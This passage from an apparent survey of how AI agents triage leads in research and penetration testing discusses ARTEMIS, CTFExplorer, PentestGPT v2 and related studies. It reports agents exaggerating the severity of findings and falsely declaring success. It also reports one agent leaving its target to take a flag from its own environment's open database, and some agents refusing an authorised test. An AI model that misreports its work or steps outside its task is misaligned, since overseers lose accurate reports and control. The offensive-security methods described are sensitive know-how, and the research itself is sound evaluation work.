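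The best models have closed about half the gap between 0.608 and the noise floor, which corresponds to an error of about 0.41. The figure is about 43% if the gap is measured from the better of the two simple rules. No human experts made predictions, so we don't know whether an experienced researcher would do better or worse.

Jaffe and Sherburn included the test because good predictions can help a Researcher skip experiments with predictable results and save its chip time for uncertain ones. But a Researcher can predict scores accurately without recognising good leads. The forecast with the smallest expected absolute error is the median outcome. Pandora's box A holds a prize of 100 one time in ten and is otherwise empty, so its median is zero. A forecaster who minimises this error will predict that A is empty, even though the ideal chooser opens it first.

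The same can happen with experiments. If an unusual training method has a 10% chance of a large improvement and otherwise changes nothing, the best prediction under this measure is "no change". A test of lead selection could instead have agents estimate the probability that an experiment will beat the best score so far, and the average margin if it does. Weitzman's index uses these quantities.

### Ideas with no recorded outcome

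Every answer key except expert preference depends on somebody having pursued the idea. Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas, pursues 20 of them and publishes the 12 that work. If a tenth of the other 80 would also have worked, the laboratory has dropped eight good leads without knowing it.

A test built from the laboratory's publications contains only the 12 successes. Its internal records would add eight failures, but no information about the 80 ideas it never tried. Worse, a test that rewards models for matching the publications marks a model wrong whenever it picks one of the eight good ideas that the laboratory missed. TasteVal's prediction test has a milder form of this problem because it includes only experiments that some Researcher thought worth running.

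Zhong and colleagues tested whether proposals without a human counterpart were overlooked opportunities or weak ideas. Eleven reviewers assessed 96 proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without being told which were which. On a 0–100 scale of expected success, proposals that matched a human paper scored 15 points below the papers they matched, and those without a counterpart scored 26 points below the unmatched papers. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were mostly weaker directions.

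There are several reasons to doubt this. In the overall ratings, both groups of proposals trailed the papers by the same 11 points. The reviewers identified 86% of the proposals as AI-generated (and wrongly suspected 39% of the papers), so hiding the source didn't work very well. The papers also had an advantage unrelated to the original choice of idea, because they came from projects that had already produced something publishable, while nobody had yet found out which of the proposals would fail.

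Expected success can also differ from actual success. *IdeaTaste* cites work by Si and colleagues in which model-written ideas had an advantage in experts' ratings, but the advantage narrowed once researchers carried out the ideas.

The most direct solution is to pursue a random sample of the leads the chooser rejected. This takes a lot of work when good leads are rare. If one rejected lead in ten would have worked, a sample of 30 still has a 4% chance of containing no successes. At a week per lead, that sample would take 30 weeks of work.

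### When the model already knows the ending

Tests on published papers have a further problem, because a model may have read about the outcome during training. Removing the authors' names doesn't stop the model from recalling the outcome if the idea is recognisable. A model that has seen hundreds of papers build on a method doesn't need good judgment to call the method promising.

The models tested in TastyBench probably had this advantage, since they were from late 2025 and the papers were from early 2024. That makes their poor results more striking. Gong and colleagues used only articles published after June 2025, but they can't be sure that no frontier model had seen those articles, because companies don't disclose all their training data.

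In IdeaTaste, two of the six models finished training before 2026, so they couldn't have seen any of the papers. They reached about 26% of the human level on ideas, compared with 14% for the four newer models. Exposure to the papers therefore gave no visible advantage, though the two groups differ in other ways that could hide a benefit.

A test is safest when it uses only papers that came out after the model's training ended, but this is hard to do with citation counts, which take a year or more to become informative. By then companies have released new models that may have trained on the papers, so the papers are sure to be new mainly to models that are already out of date. Evaluators can avoid the problem by using unpublished material, as TASTE and TasteVal do, or by recording a model's predictions now and checking them later.

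### When a correct order is enough

An agent may misjudge what its leads are worth and still rank them correctly. Gong and colleagues' scoring doesn't show whether a model has done so. They report that frontier models were too generous and placed too many pitches in the middle tiers. A model that ranked all the pitches perfectly but placed every one in the second tier would be right only 25% of the time.

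When the tester needs only one way into a network and ranks her leads by probability of success per hour, only the order of the leads matters. Overestimating every probability by the same factor leaves that order unchanged, but errors that vary from lead to lead can change it, for example when penetration-testing agents misjudge how many steps a path will take.

When the prizes differ, even a consistent error in the probabilities can change the order of the boxes. Suppose Pandora halves all three probabilities. Box A's index falls from 50 to 0, while B's falls only from 32 to 24 and C's from 8.9 to 7.8. She now ranks A last and sees no reason to open it, even though she has ranked the boxes' chances of success correctly. Underestimating the probabilities this way most affects long shots with large prizes.

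A ranking doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful. Suppose the true values of a dozen leads and the model's estimates both follow bell curves, and the model picks the better of two random leads 60% of the time. The lead it ranks first will then be, on average, about 0.5 standard deviations better than the mean. With 77% accuracy the advantage is about 1.2 standard deviations, and with a perfect ranking it is 1.6. These figures don't apply directly to Fable 5 and the human researchers in TASTE, because TASTE uses pairs with unusually clear differences, and accuracy on random pairs would probably be lower.

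Ranking needn't take many judgments either. Comparing a dozen leads two at a time takes 66 comparisons, while scoring them separately takes only 12 judgments. Separate scoring was almost as accurate in TASTE, where Fable 5 judged 58% of the pairs correctly when it scored each proposal separately and 60% when it saw both together.

But an agent can't learn from a ranking whether its best lead is worth pursuing. If all twelve of the tester's suspicious services are harmless, investigating even the top one wastes eight hours. She needs an estimate of its chance of success to know that she should look elsewhere.

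## Choosing among many targets in penetration tests

A tester who gives up on the services she found suspicious can move on to other machines, and a large organisation may have thousands. She has to decide how many to examine and how long to spend on each. Most of the oddities she finds will be harmless, so she also has to work out which to report.

### Broad and deep search

In *The Industrial Age of Hacking* (2020), Nosco, Ziegler and colleagues argue that hackers tend to pick one program and put a lot of work into it before they have any sign that it contains bugs, an approach the paper calls depth-first search. In the alternative it proposes, breadth-first search, hackers do just enough work on each of many programs for an automated tool to take over, and return to a program only when the tool has finished.

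In a November 2019 experiment, twelve volunteers from US Cyber Command tried both strategies, divided into two teams with similar experience. Both teams worked on a four-year-old version of OpenWrt, an operating system for internet routers. One team spent four days on only two programs, the remote-login server and the web server that OpenWrt runs by default. The other team could choose from about 1,000 other programs, and its leader encouraged it to give up quickly and pick targets it could finish in two hours. The teams then swapped strategies for another four days.

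Both teams relied mainly on fuzzing, in which a computer feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs until something crashes. Someone first has to write a harness, the code that delivers the inputs to the program. Nosco and colleagues ran every harness for 24 hours, repeated this three times, and counted the distinct bugs.

| Team and strategy | Harnesses written | Distinct bugs in each of the three runs |
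|---|---|---|
| Team A, deep (first week) | 8 | 3, 2, 3 |
| Team A, broad (second week) | 42 | 31, 23, 40 |
| Team B, broad (first week) | 61 | 42, 49, 40 |
| Team B, deep (second week) | 12 | 4, 4, 4 |

With the broad strategy, each team wrote about five times as many harnesses and found a little more than twice as many bugs per harness, for at least ten times as many bugs in total. The comparisons within a single team or week all missed the researchers' strict threshold for significance (p below 0.02), but the combined data met it (p = 0.002). The broad searches also found more serious kinds of bugs, including some that let a program write outside its own memory.

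One objection is that the broad teams had 500 times as many programs to search, and that the two programs in the deep condition were harder than average. Nosco and colleagues agree, but reply that this is why broad search works, since real systems do contain easy bugs in places that nobody has checked. Their reply is fair if all bugs count equally, but the experiment didn't score bugs by severity, and a single hole in a remote-login server that runs on every router may matter more than forty crashes in optional programs. The team leaders were also investigators on the study, and may have favoured the broad strategy without meaning to.

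The participants hardly ranked the 1,000 programs and tended to work through the unsorted list from top to bottom. The advantage of the broad strategy therefore came mostly from leaving hard targets quickly, and a sorted list might have increased it. Nosco and colleagues offer a formula for sorting targets by expected profit, which is the likelihood of success multiplied by the target's value, minus the product of the time and skill it requires. A team with a fixed number of days would probably do better to rank targets by value per day, because one large target with a high profit can take up the time needed for several small ones that are worth more together.

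Under the broad strategy, participants could also pass a target to someone else instead of pursuing or dropping it. A novice who got stuck wrote down what they had learned and moved the program to a queue for more experienced colleagues. This makes sense because the value of a lead depends on who pursues it, and it saves the experts from spending time on easy work.

### Intuition and checklists

Researchers know less about how individual testers choose. In their interview study, *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023), Happe and Cito point out that earlier research had described patterns of attack after the fact without examining how hackers select their attacks. According to the summary of the study in *LLMs as Hackers* (2023), the hackers interviewed said that they search for vulnerabilities by intuition or with checklists. The checklists often name classes of weakness to test for.

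Intuition seems to require experience. Nosco and colleagues quote another study of practitioners, which found that those without experience to guide their triage relied on chance, or on curiosity and persistence. But interviews can't show how good anyone's intuition is, because people tend to remember the hunches that worked.

A checklist is much easier to give to an agent. *LLMs as Hackers* does this with optional hints that name a class of weakness, such as badly configured administrator permissions, but not the specific flaw. Such a hint narrows the agent's choice, so comparing its scores with and without the hint gives a rough idea of how much its score drops when it has to choose for itself.

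### Professionals and agents on a live network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had people and AI agents test the same computer science networks at a large university, which contain about 8,000 machines. They paid ten professionals $2,000 each to take part. They instructed participants to work as they normally would, prioritise severe weaknesses, and use their own judgment about what deserved their time.

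Lin and colleagues also ran several existing agents and their own new scaffold, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervisor model keeps a list of tasks and starts sub-agents to work on them, and a separate module checks each finding before submission. One version used GPT-5 throughout, and the other used a changing set of models as supervisor and Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Both ran for sixteen hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten hours, to match the time the professionals had.

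Each valid finding earned points for severity and for technical difficulty. A critical weakness was worth 8 points, a high one 5, a medium one 3, a low one 2 and an informational one 1. The difficulty score depended on how hard the weakness was to detect (D) and how hard it was to exploit (E). It was D + E if the tester exploited the weakness and D − 0.2E if the tester only confirmed that it existed. A high-severity weakness with D = 2 and E = 5 would earn 12 points in total if exploited and 6 if only confirmed.

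| Tester | Findings submitted | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| Second professional | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| Third professional | 13 | 13 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

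Three other agents found nothing. Two refused the task, and one stalled in the early scanning phase.

The ranking depends heavily on the scoring rule. The third professional had thirteen valid findings, as many as the first, and a higher severity total, but the difficulty score implies that this person exploited at most three of them. Lin and colleagues deliberately rewarded difficult exploits over the easy finds that ordinary penetration testing favours. A client who wanted a long list of things to fix might well have preferred the third professional's report to the second's, which had only eight findings.

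People and agents divided their effort differently. One professional noted that a directory server was "less interesting but still worth investigating later" and never went back to it, although other participants reported a weakness there. ARTEMIS is less likely to forget a lead this way, because it starts a sub-agent as soon as a scan finds something interesting. It ran an average of 2.8 sub-agents at once, and at most eight. An agent that can pursue several leads in parallel has fewer choices to make, as long as its budget lasts.

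The best professionals used one weakness to find others, while ARTEMIS tended to report what it had found and move on. On one remote-control device, it reported minor configuration errors but missed a flaw, found by 80% of the professionals, that let anyone take over the Windows machine behind it. Lin and colleagues attribute this partly to haste and partly to the agent's trouble with graphical interfaces.

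In another case, the human professionals gave up too soon. Six of the ten found a weakness in a server-management device, but none found the same weakness in an older device because their browsers could not load its page, which used outdated encryption. Both versions of ARTEMIS worked from the command line, set their tools to ignore the encryption problem, and got in.

Lin and colleagues tested whether ARTEMIS could have exploited the weaknesses it missed by sending the GPT-5 version back to look for four of them. They used five levels of hint, and at the lowest level the agent learned only which machine to examine. It found each weakness at least once. They conclude that ARTEMIS has more trouble spotting weaknesses than exploiting them.

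This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. The agent had one trial for each weakness at each level of hint, and it succeeded in eight of the twenty. It found three of the four weaknesses with the fullest hints and one with just the name of the machine. A full hint might also make the exploit easier to carry out, so the improvement may not come entirely from better choices. In one failed trial, the agent submitted six findings and none was the weakness it was looking for, probably because it moves on from a machine once it has something to report.

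GPT-5 scored 53.2 points with the ARTEMIS scaffold but only 19.4 with CyAgent. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges with one target each, it solved 48.6% of the tasks with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. ARTEMIS therefore seems to help mainly when there are many targets to manage. It also worked far longer than CyAgent, which stopped on its own in just under two hours, and Codex, which did so in under twenty minutes. Some of the gap may come from working longer rather than from better selection, and each combination ran only once on the live network.

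Nobody knows how many weaknesses the network contained, so nobody can calculate what share each tester found. Together, the ten professionals found 49 distinct weaknesses. The most any one of them found was 13, which is at most 27% of the total. The true share is probably much lower, because most of the 49 were found by only one or two people each, which suggests that ten more professionals would probably have found many new ones.

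The study also can't be repeated exactly, because the university has since fixed everything the testers reported. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* says the same is true of discoveries in real systems generally, because the results depend on timing, tools and luck, and evaluators can't fairly reuse a weakness after someone has disclosed it.

### Forty services with known answers

A benchmark with planted flags solves both problems. CTFExplorer has one flag in each of its forty web services and doesn't tell the agent where the weaknesses are. Evaluators can calculate precision, the share of submitted flags that are correct, and recall, the share of the forty flags that the agent found. An agent that submits ten flags, nine of them correct, has a precision of 90% and a recall of 22.5%.

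Those are Claude Opus 4.5's actual figures in the first version of the benchmark, which Rani, Milner and colleagues (2026) published as *CyberExplorer*. The table shows all five models' results.

| Model | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision | Vulnerabilities reported | Average cost per service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 536 | $4.52 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9 | 2 | 82% | 17 | $0.66 |
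| GPT 5.2 | 6 | 4 | 60% | 352 | $1.40 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 5 | 3 | 63% | 170 | $1.23 |
| Qwen 3 | 3 | 14 | 18% | 100 | $1.23 |

Opus and Gemini found the same number of flags, but Opus spent about $20 per correct flag and Gemini about $3. A separate model call extracted 536 reported vulnerabilities from the logs of Opus's runs, 152 of them rated high or critical, and 17 from Gemini's. Rani and colleagues present these reports as useful security intelligence that agents can gather even when they fail to get the flag, but acknowledge that the reports don't show that anyone could exploit the weaknesses. A long list may therefore reflect good reconnaissance or a low standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

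Rani and colleagues also compare what each model spent on services it "solved" with what it spent on dead ends. For Opus, an average dead end cost $5.44 and an average solved service $1.78, and about 90% of its spending went on dead ends. The comparison is much less reliable for some other models. The averages imply that 37 of the 40 services were counted as solved for DeepSeek, although it found only five correct flags, and 22 for GPT 5.2, although it found six. The "solved" group evidently includes many false successes, so we can't tell from these figures how much cheaper real successes were than dead ends.

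In the later version, CTFExplorer, Gemini 3 Pro found 11 correct flags, DeepSeek V4 Pro found 8, and GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 found 7 each. Opus had tied for first in the earlier version. If we treat the forty services as a random sample, Gemini's four-flag lead over Opus is only slightly larger than its standard error, so neither version's ranking is very reliable.

Two other figures in CTFExplorer are inconsistent. Opus has perfect precision in the text but 87.5% in the table, which fits seven correct flags out of eight. The benchmark also reports exploration efficiency, the share of explored services that the agent solved. DeepSeek's is 21.05%, or 8 out of 38. Gemini's is listed as 64.5%, but 11 out of 40 would be 27.5%, and no whole number of explored services gives 64.5% with 11 solved. Another measure, targets resolved, is supposed to count solved services but appears to count explored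 ones. Until these figures are corrected, the number of correct flags is the safest result to use.

The design also leaves the models with little triage to do between services. After an initial scan, a program called the dispatcher takes a batch of services from a queue and assigns each one to its own team of agents. It takes the next batch when every team has finished, so the models don't decide which services to attack first. Each service also has its own spending limit, so they can't move money from a hopeless service to a promising one.

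Suppose the limit is $1 per service and ten of the services would each cost $3 to solve. No agent could solve those ten within the limit, so CTFExplorer can't distinguish an agent that would recognise them from one that would not. With the same $40 in a single shared budget, an agent could solve all ten and have $10 left for the others.

Within each service, the model still decides which weakness to test for, whether to request more money, and whether a string it has found is really the flag. In the earlier version, up to seven agents worked on a service one after another, each starting with 30 cents and its predecessors' notes. If several attempts found nothing of at least medium severity, a rule marked the service as a dead end. The decision to give up was therefore partly built into the scaffold.

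Another limitation is that every service in the results contains a flag. A diagram in the *CyberExplorer* paper shows websites without vulnerabilities as noise, but the experiments cover forty services and forty flags, and CTFExplorer doesn't describe any decoy sites. An agent therefore loses nothing by assuming that every target has a weakness, as in an ordinary capture-the-flag test.

Some newer work does include decoys. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) lists the number of decoys in each of its simulated networks. It also has a separate set of 15 web applications, each with 3 to 16 vulnerabilities (110 in total), so evaluators can measure recall across several weaknesses in an application instead of only checking for a single flag.

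*WebMaze* (2026) defends a website by adding fake pages to distract AI scanners. It measures what share of the distinct pages a scanner requests are fake. This could serve as a simple measure of wasted pursuit, but it doesn't account for how much effort the scanner spends on each page. A scanner that recognises each decoy after one request can have the same percentage as one that spends an hour attacking every fake page.

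### Telling real findings from false ones

Wiz Research and Irregular observed that agents exaggerate minor findings when they have no clear sign of success. The university study allows a rough check on this, because Lin and colleagues list both the severity each tester claimed and the severity they assigned after review. The mixed-model version of ARTEMIS overstated the severity of three of its nine valid findings. For example, it rated open access to an environmental monitoring system as high, while the reviewers rated it low. CyAgent overstated three of eight across its two models, the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS overstated none of six, and the professionals overstated about one in ten. The samples are small, but exaggeration seems to vary a lot between agents.

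A finding can also be real but useless. Irregular points out that a system may never run the vulnerable code, or that an attacker may have no way to reach it. Even a correct flag doesn't prove that the agent found the intended weakness. In one of Wiz Research and Irregular's tests, an agent ran out of ideas for attacking a website and began to explore the environment it was running in. A configuration error had left a database open, and the agent found the flag there and submitted it without having found the weakness in the website.

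False findings are a bigger problem when real ones are rare. Suppose an agent examines 1,000 possible weaknesses, of which 10 are real. It recognises 90% of the real ones and mistakes 5% of the harmless ones for real. It therefore reports 9 real weaknesses and about 50 false ones, so its precision is only 15%, even though it judges about 95% of all the candidates correctly. In general,

precision = rd / (rd + (1 − r)f),

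where r is the share of candidates that are real, d is the share of real ones that the agent detects, and f is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly reports.

If half of the 1,000 candidates were real, the same agent would have a precision of 95%. A benchmark full of real weaknesses can make an agent look much more trustworthy than it would be on a well-maintained network. Better detection hardly helps when real weaknesses are rare. With only ten real weaknesses, finding all of them would raise the agent's precision only to 17%. To reach 50% at its original detection rate, the agent would have to cut its false alarm rate from 5% to 0.9%.

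A tester also has to check the reports. If each one takes an hour, all 59 would take more than a forty-hour week and lead to nine repairs.

To reduce this burden, ARTEMIS checks its own findings in three steps. A module first checks that each report describes a plausible weakness, is within the agreed scope and is not a duplicate. It then tries to reproduce the weakness. If a report fails either step, the module sends it back to the supervisor with an explanation. Otherwise, the module assigns a severity and submits the report.

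A second check can raise precision a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. If the checker in the example also accepts 90% of real weaknesses and 5% of harmless ones, about 8 real reports and 2 or 3 false ones would remain, and precision would rise from 15% to 77%. But if half of the false reports come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares, and it accepts all of that half, about 26 false reports would remain and precision would be only 24%.

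ARTEMIS probably makes some of these shared errors. In one false report, it claimed to have logged in with a default password because the server had returned a code that normally means success. In fact, the login had failed and the server had sent the agent back to the login page. Repeating the attempt would produce the same code, so a checker would miss the mistake without also looking at the page.

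Even after these checks, six of the 22 findings submitted by the two versions of ARTEMIS were false and one was a duplicate. The professionals submitted 71 findings, of which one was false and one a duplicate. The scores don't reflect this difference because false findings neither earned nor lost points. A penalty of five points for each false finding would have moved the mixed-model version of ARTEMIS from second place to fourth.

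## Deciding when to drop a lead

Checking a false finding takes somebody an hour, but an agent can lose a week to a lead that never produces a finding. The ideal chooser avoids this by dropping a lead as soon as its index falls below another lead's. Real agents don't know the odds needed to calculate an index, so they need a cruder sign that a lead is going badly.

Deng and colleagues built such a sign into an agent called PentestGPT v2. They attribute all the search and memory failures in their sample, 58% of the total, to agents being unable to judge how difficult a path is while they are on it. That explanation best fits the 28% that were strictly errors of triage. It fits memory failures less well, because an agent that has forgotten a password mainly needs better notes.

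### A difficulty score for attack paths

PentestGPT v2 arranges its leads as a tree in which each branch is a possible path of attack. It gives every branch a Task Difficulty Index,

TDI = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S).

All four quantities run from 0 to 1, and a higher total means a harder branch. H is the model's estimate of how many steps remain, rescaled so that the branch with the fewest gets 0 and the one with the most gets 1. E is the average strength of the evidence along the branch. An open port counts as 0.3, a software version with known weaknesses as 0.5, a confirmed weakness with an available exploit as 0.8, and a working password as 1. C is the share of the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) the agent has filled. S is the agent's success rate on the branch so far, adjusted so that one or two attempts can't push it to 0 or 1.

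Suppose one branch leads to an old web server. The path looks long (H = 0.8), the only evidence is an open port (E = 0.3), the context window is half full (C = 0.5), and most attempts have failed (S = 0.25). The score is 0.24 + 0.21 + 0.10 + 0.15, or 0.70. The agent gathers more information if the score is above 0.6 and attacks if it is below 0.3. In between, the model decides. The agent drops a branch if its score is still above 0.8 after three attempts. At 0.70, it keeps the web server and looks for better evidence.

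Failure alone can't get this branch dropped. If every further attempt failed, S would approach 0 and the score would approach only 0.75. With these weights and the weakest evidence on the scale, no branch can score above 0.8 until the context window is at least 45% full, and how full the window is has little to do with whether the web server is worth attacking.

Good evidence also raises E slowly, because E is an average. In an example from Deng and colleagues, a branch ends in a confirmed database weakness, but three weaker pieces of evidence come before it, so E is only 0.475. If the web server had that E and nothing else changed, it would score about 0.65, and the agent would keep gathering information about a weakness it had already confirmed.

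Deng and colleagues rescale H because models are bad at estimating the number of steps. In a pilot on 50 records, the estimates were off by 4.2 steps on average, in an environment where a successful attack takes five to ten. But the estimated order of the branches was roughly right, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Rescaling keeps the order and discards the unreliable totals, though it exaggerates small differences. If the agent has two branches, estimated at four and five steps, one gets 0 and the other gets 1.

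To choose its next branch, the agent ranks them by

P + √2 × √(ln N / n) − 0.5 × TDI,

where P is the branch's estimated promise, N is the number of actions so far and n is the number spent on that branch. The middle term is a bonus for neglected branches. After 20 actions, a branch that has received 16 of them gets a bonus of 0.61, and one that has received 4 gets 1.22. Neither this formula nor the TDI has a separate term for how much a success would be worth, so a minor web page and the company's main password server can get the same priority.

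### A machine won and a machine lost

On 13 practice machines, the original PentestGPT took 12.4 steps on average before changing course, and the new version took 5.1. The backtracking rate rose from 8% to 34%, and successful changes of course rose from 0.4 to 2.6 per machine.

An agent can backtrack too much. Deng and colleagues tuned the agent on 30 other records. Without the difficulty penalty in the ranking formula, its backtracking rate was 12% and it completed 68.4% of subtasks. With the penalty they chose, it backtracked at a rate of 34% and completed 73.8%. Doubling that penalty raised the backtracking rate to 51% but lowered completion to 69.8%. An evaluator who counted changes of course without checking their results would have ranked the agent with the doubled penalty above the one that completed the most subtasks.

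A machine called Falafel shows the benefit of dropping a lead. Both versions of the agent extracted scrambled passwords from its database. The old agent tried to crack them 47 times with different word lists and never tried anything else. In the new agent, repeated failures raised the score of that branch, and the agent looked for other ways past the login page. It found that the website treated certain scrambled passwords as the number zero, so the site would accept a different password if its scrambled form was also treated as zero. The agent found this trick in its store of security documentation, so it needed the right reference material as well as the decision to move on.

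PlayerTwo was the only one of the 13 machines that the new agent failed to break into. The way in was through a game server whose custom communication protocol has no public documentation. The agent identified the server correctly, sent it malformed inputs three times without success, and dropped the branch. The path was solvable, but the score can't distinguish an unfamiliar path from a hopeless one, because both have long estimates, weak evidence and early failures. Deng and colleagues concede this. They didn't make the agent continue, so nobody knows whether it would have succeeded with more time.

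The tuning runs also show how the two triage errors trade off.

| When the agent drops a branch | Subtasks completed | Branches wrongly dropped | Attempts wasted on hopeless branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDI above 0.7 after 2 attempts | 71.2% | 8.4% | 2.1 |
| TDI above 0.8 after 3 attempts | 73.8% | 2.8% | 4.1 |
| TDI above 0.9 after 3 attempts | 72.1% | 1.2% | 6.9 |

Deng and colleagues don't explain how they decided that a dropped branch would have worked. Even if their 2.8% figure is right, agents may still drop a large share of the good leads. Suppose an agent meets 100 leads, five of them good, and drops 95, including two of the good ones. Only about 2% of its drops were wrong, but it dropped 40% of the good leads.

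### How much the planner adds

Deng and colleagues started with a basic agent running on GPT-5.2 and added the new agent's parts one at a time to find out what each contributes.

| Agent | Web tasks solved (of 104) | Machines broken into (of 13) | Network hosts taken over (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With better tools | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With the planner as well | 77% | 11 | 3 |
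| With the memory system as well | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The planner raised the score on the web tasks by 9 percentage points and added two machines and one host. Better tools helped most on the short web tasks and not at all on the network, where attacks take many steps. One would expect this pattern if choosing between leads matters more in longer tasks.

But the order was fixed, so the table shows only what the planner adds to an agent that already has the tools and lacks the memory system. The planner's contribution could be larger or smaller in a different order. The planner also combines the tree, the difficulty score and the rule for dropping branches, so we can't credit the gains to better dropping alone. The samples are small too. A difference of one host in five could easily be luck, and 9 points on 104 tasks is only about 1.5 times the standard error if we treat the two results as independent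 samples.

An outside test found a much smaller advantage. In *MazeRunner*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran PentestGPT v2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on ten newly released machines. It completed 36.2% of the 149 subtasks, while Claude Code, a general programming agent with no special planner for security work, completed 34.2%, a difference of three subtasks. Li and colleagues think the original results were higher because the agent could find other people's solutions online. In their own test, they forbade looking up solutions and discarded everything an agent did after reading one.

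Li and colleagues were testing their own rival system, which scored 47.7%, and they used a weaker model than the one behind the best original results. Deng and colleagues also have evidence from a live competition in 2025, in which their agent broke into 10 of 13 new machines before the organisers had released any solutions, though unofficial ones may have been circulating.

PentestGPT v2 doesn't seem to drop leads too readily, judging by its failures in the new test. Li and colleagues found that it gave up too early in 2 of its 19 unsuccessful runs, while Claude Code did so in 6 of its 20. They blamed 13 of the 19 on planning errors, such as pursuing the wrong weakness despite having enough clues. On one machine, they judged 281 of its 390 commands invalid, a category that includes repeating scans and persisting with an exploit after three failures.

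Their own system gives the decision to a separate reviewer model, which reads the record of each failed task and classifies the failure as a wrong path, faulty execution or a missing precondition. Removing the reviewer lowered completion from 73.5% to 51.5% and raised token use by over 80%. That comparison covers only five machines, which Li and colleagues chose because the full system had done well on them, so it probably exaggerates the benefit.

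Deng and colleagues also claim that better models won't remove the need for such planning. They based this on models from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, which have all since been replaced by newer ones. The evidence was mixed even then. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, found that Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 outperformed every earlier specialised system they tested. But it improved by more than 20% when a conventional planning program chose its next steps, using explicit rules about what each action requires and achieves. Li and colleagues later observed that Kimi K3 could sometimes compensate for having no planner by revising its own actions, although its costs were high and unpredictable.

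### Carrying on after the evidence has turned

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Assistant to Agent*, read the records of 291 failed attempts by three systems to exploit publicly known weaknesses. In 67% of them, the agent repeated something that had already failed in the same run, and in 56% it drifted into irrelevant or unpromising work. These shares are far higher than Deng and colleagues' 16% for premature commitment, partly because Yu and colleagues could give one run several labels. Of the runs that drifted, 75% also repeated mistakes, compared with 67% of all failed runs. The link between drift and repetition is therefore fairly weak, though Yu and colleagues describe it as strong.

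Repetition can also come from poor memory. *From Capabilities to Performance* (Huang, Dave and colleagues, 2025) reports that repetition was most common in systems whose parts didn't share information, so the agents reissued commands they had already completed.

An agent may fail to drop a lead because it doesn't notice the bad signs or because it notices them and carries on. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, distinguished between these explanations with a search tool that they could break on purpose. When broken, it returned paragraphs about unrelated subjects. The agents had to answer a question within eight actions. After each result, the researchers asked a copy of the agent whether the result was useful, so that asking couldn't influence the run.

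The agents correctly called the broken tool's results useless 97–100% of the time, but most of them seldom acted on that judgment. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one. When Zhang and colleagues forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

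Advice in the prompt helped little. Small models that knew their budget waited until the last action to answer, and when the budget doubled, they waited twice as long without doing any better. Agents shown a running count of useless results didn't use it to decide when to stop. But a scaffold that removed every option except answering after five useless results in a row raised Haiku's average success rate from 50% to 60% across a mix of working, broken and recovering tools.

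This was an easy case for the rule, though, because any tool that recovered did so within three results. Five useless results in a row therefore nearly always meant that the tool had failed for good. Five failures against a login page are much weaker evidence, as PlayerTwo shows.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, found that models also overestimate their chances of finishing. They ran five models on puzzles, searches, software repairs and a simulated warehouse, and asked them at every step whether they could still succeed within the budget. In runs that ended in failure, the models still judged success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. They recognised failure only in the last fifth of the run.

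Stopping a run whenever the model labeled the task impossible saved 28–64% of the tokens used on failed runs but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Whether this is a good trade depends on what else the agent could do. Suppose that 100 runs use the same number of tokens each and half of them fail, and that early stopping saves 40% of the tokens used on the failures but loses three successes. The saved tokens are enough for 20 more runs. If other tasks are waiting, those runs should produce nine or ten successes, more than the three lost. If no other tasks are waiting, early stopping saves those tokens but still loses the three successes.

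People also persist too long. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) uses a task from earlier research in which people kept working towards a goal long after another had become more valuable. The indifference point measures this bias. It is how much better the alternative must be before someone is as likely to switch as to stay, and it is zero for an ideal chooser.

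### Quitting while there is more to gain

The opposite error is common in long research tasks. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 665 runs by seven models on AutoLab, a set of 36 research-engineering tasks with budgets of 2 to 12 hours. In 66% of the runs, the agent chose to stop, typically after about a third of its time. Those agents dropped the whole task rather than a single lead. Models in TasteVal rarely cancelled an experiment, but the rules there didn't let them finish early.

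The agents seem to stop because they have submitted something, not because they have stopped making progress. The last submission before stopping was a new best 26% of the time, compared with 47% for other submissions in the same runs. In 87% of these endings, the agent declared the work complete in its final message. Yu and colleagues found a similar problem in security, where only 69 of the systems' 132 claimed successes were valid. An agent that wrongly concludes it has succeeded drops a lead without deciding that the lead is bad.

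Zheng and colleagues estimated how much more the agents that stopped early would have gained by continuing. They compared each stopped run with runs of the same model on the same task that had a similar score when it stopped but kept going. Those runs gained another 4.8 points out of 100 by the deadline. On FrontierSWE, a set of long software tasks, the gain was 7.2 points. The agents that continued may have had better ideas left to try, so these figures could overstate what a stopped agent would have gained.

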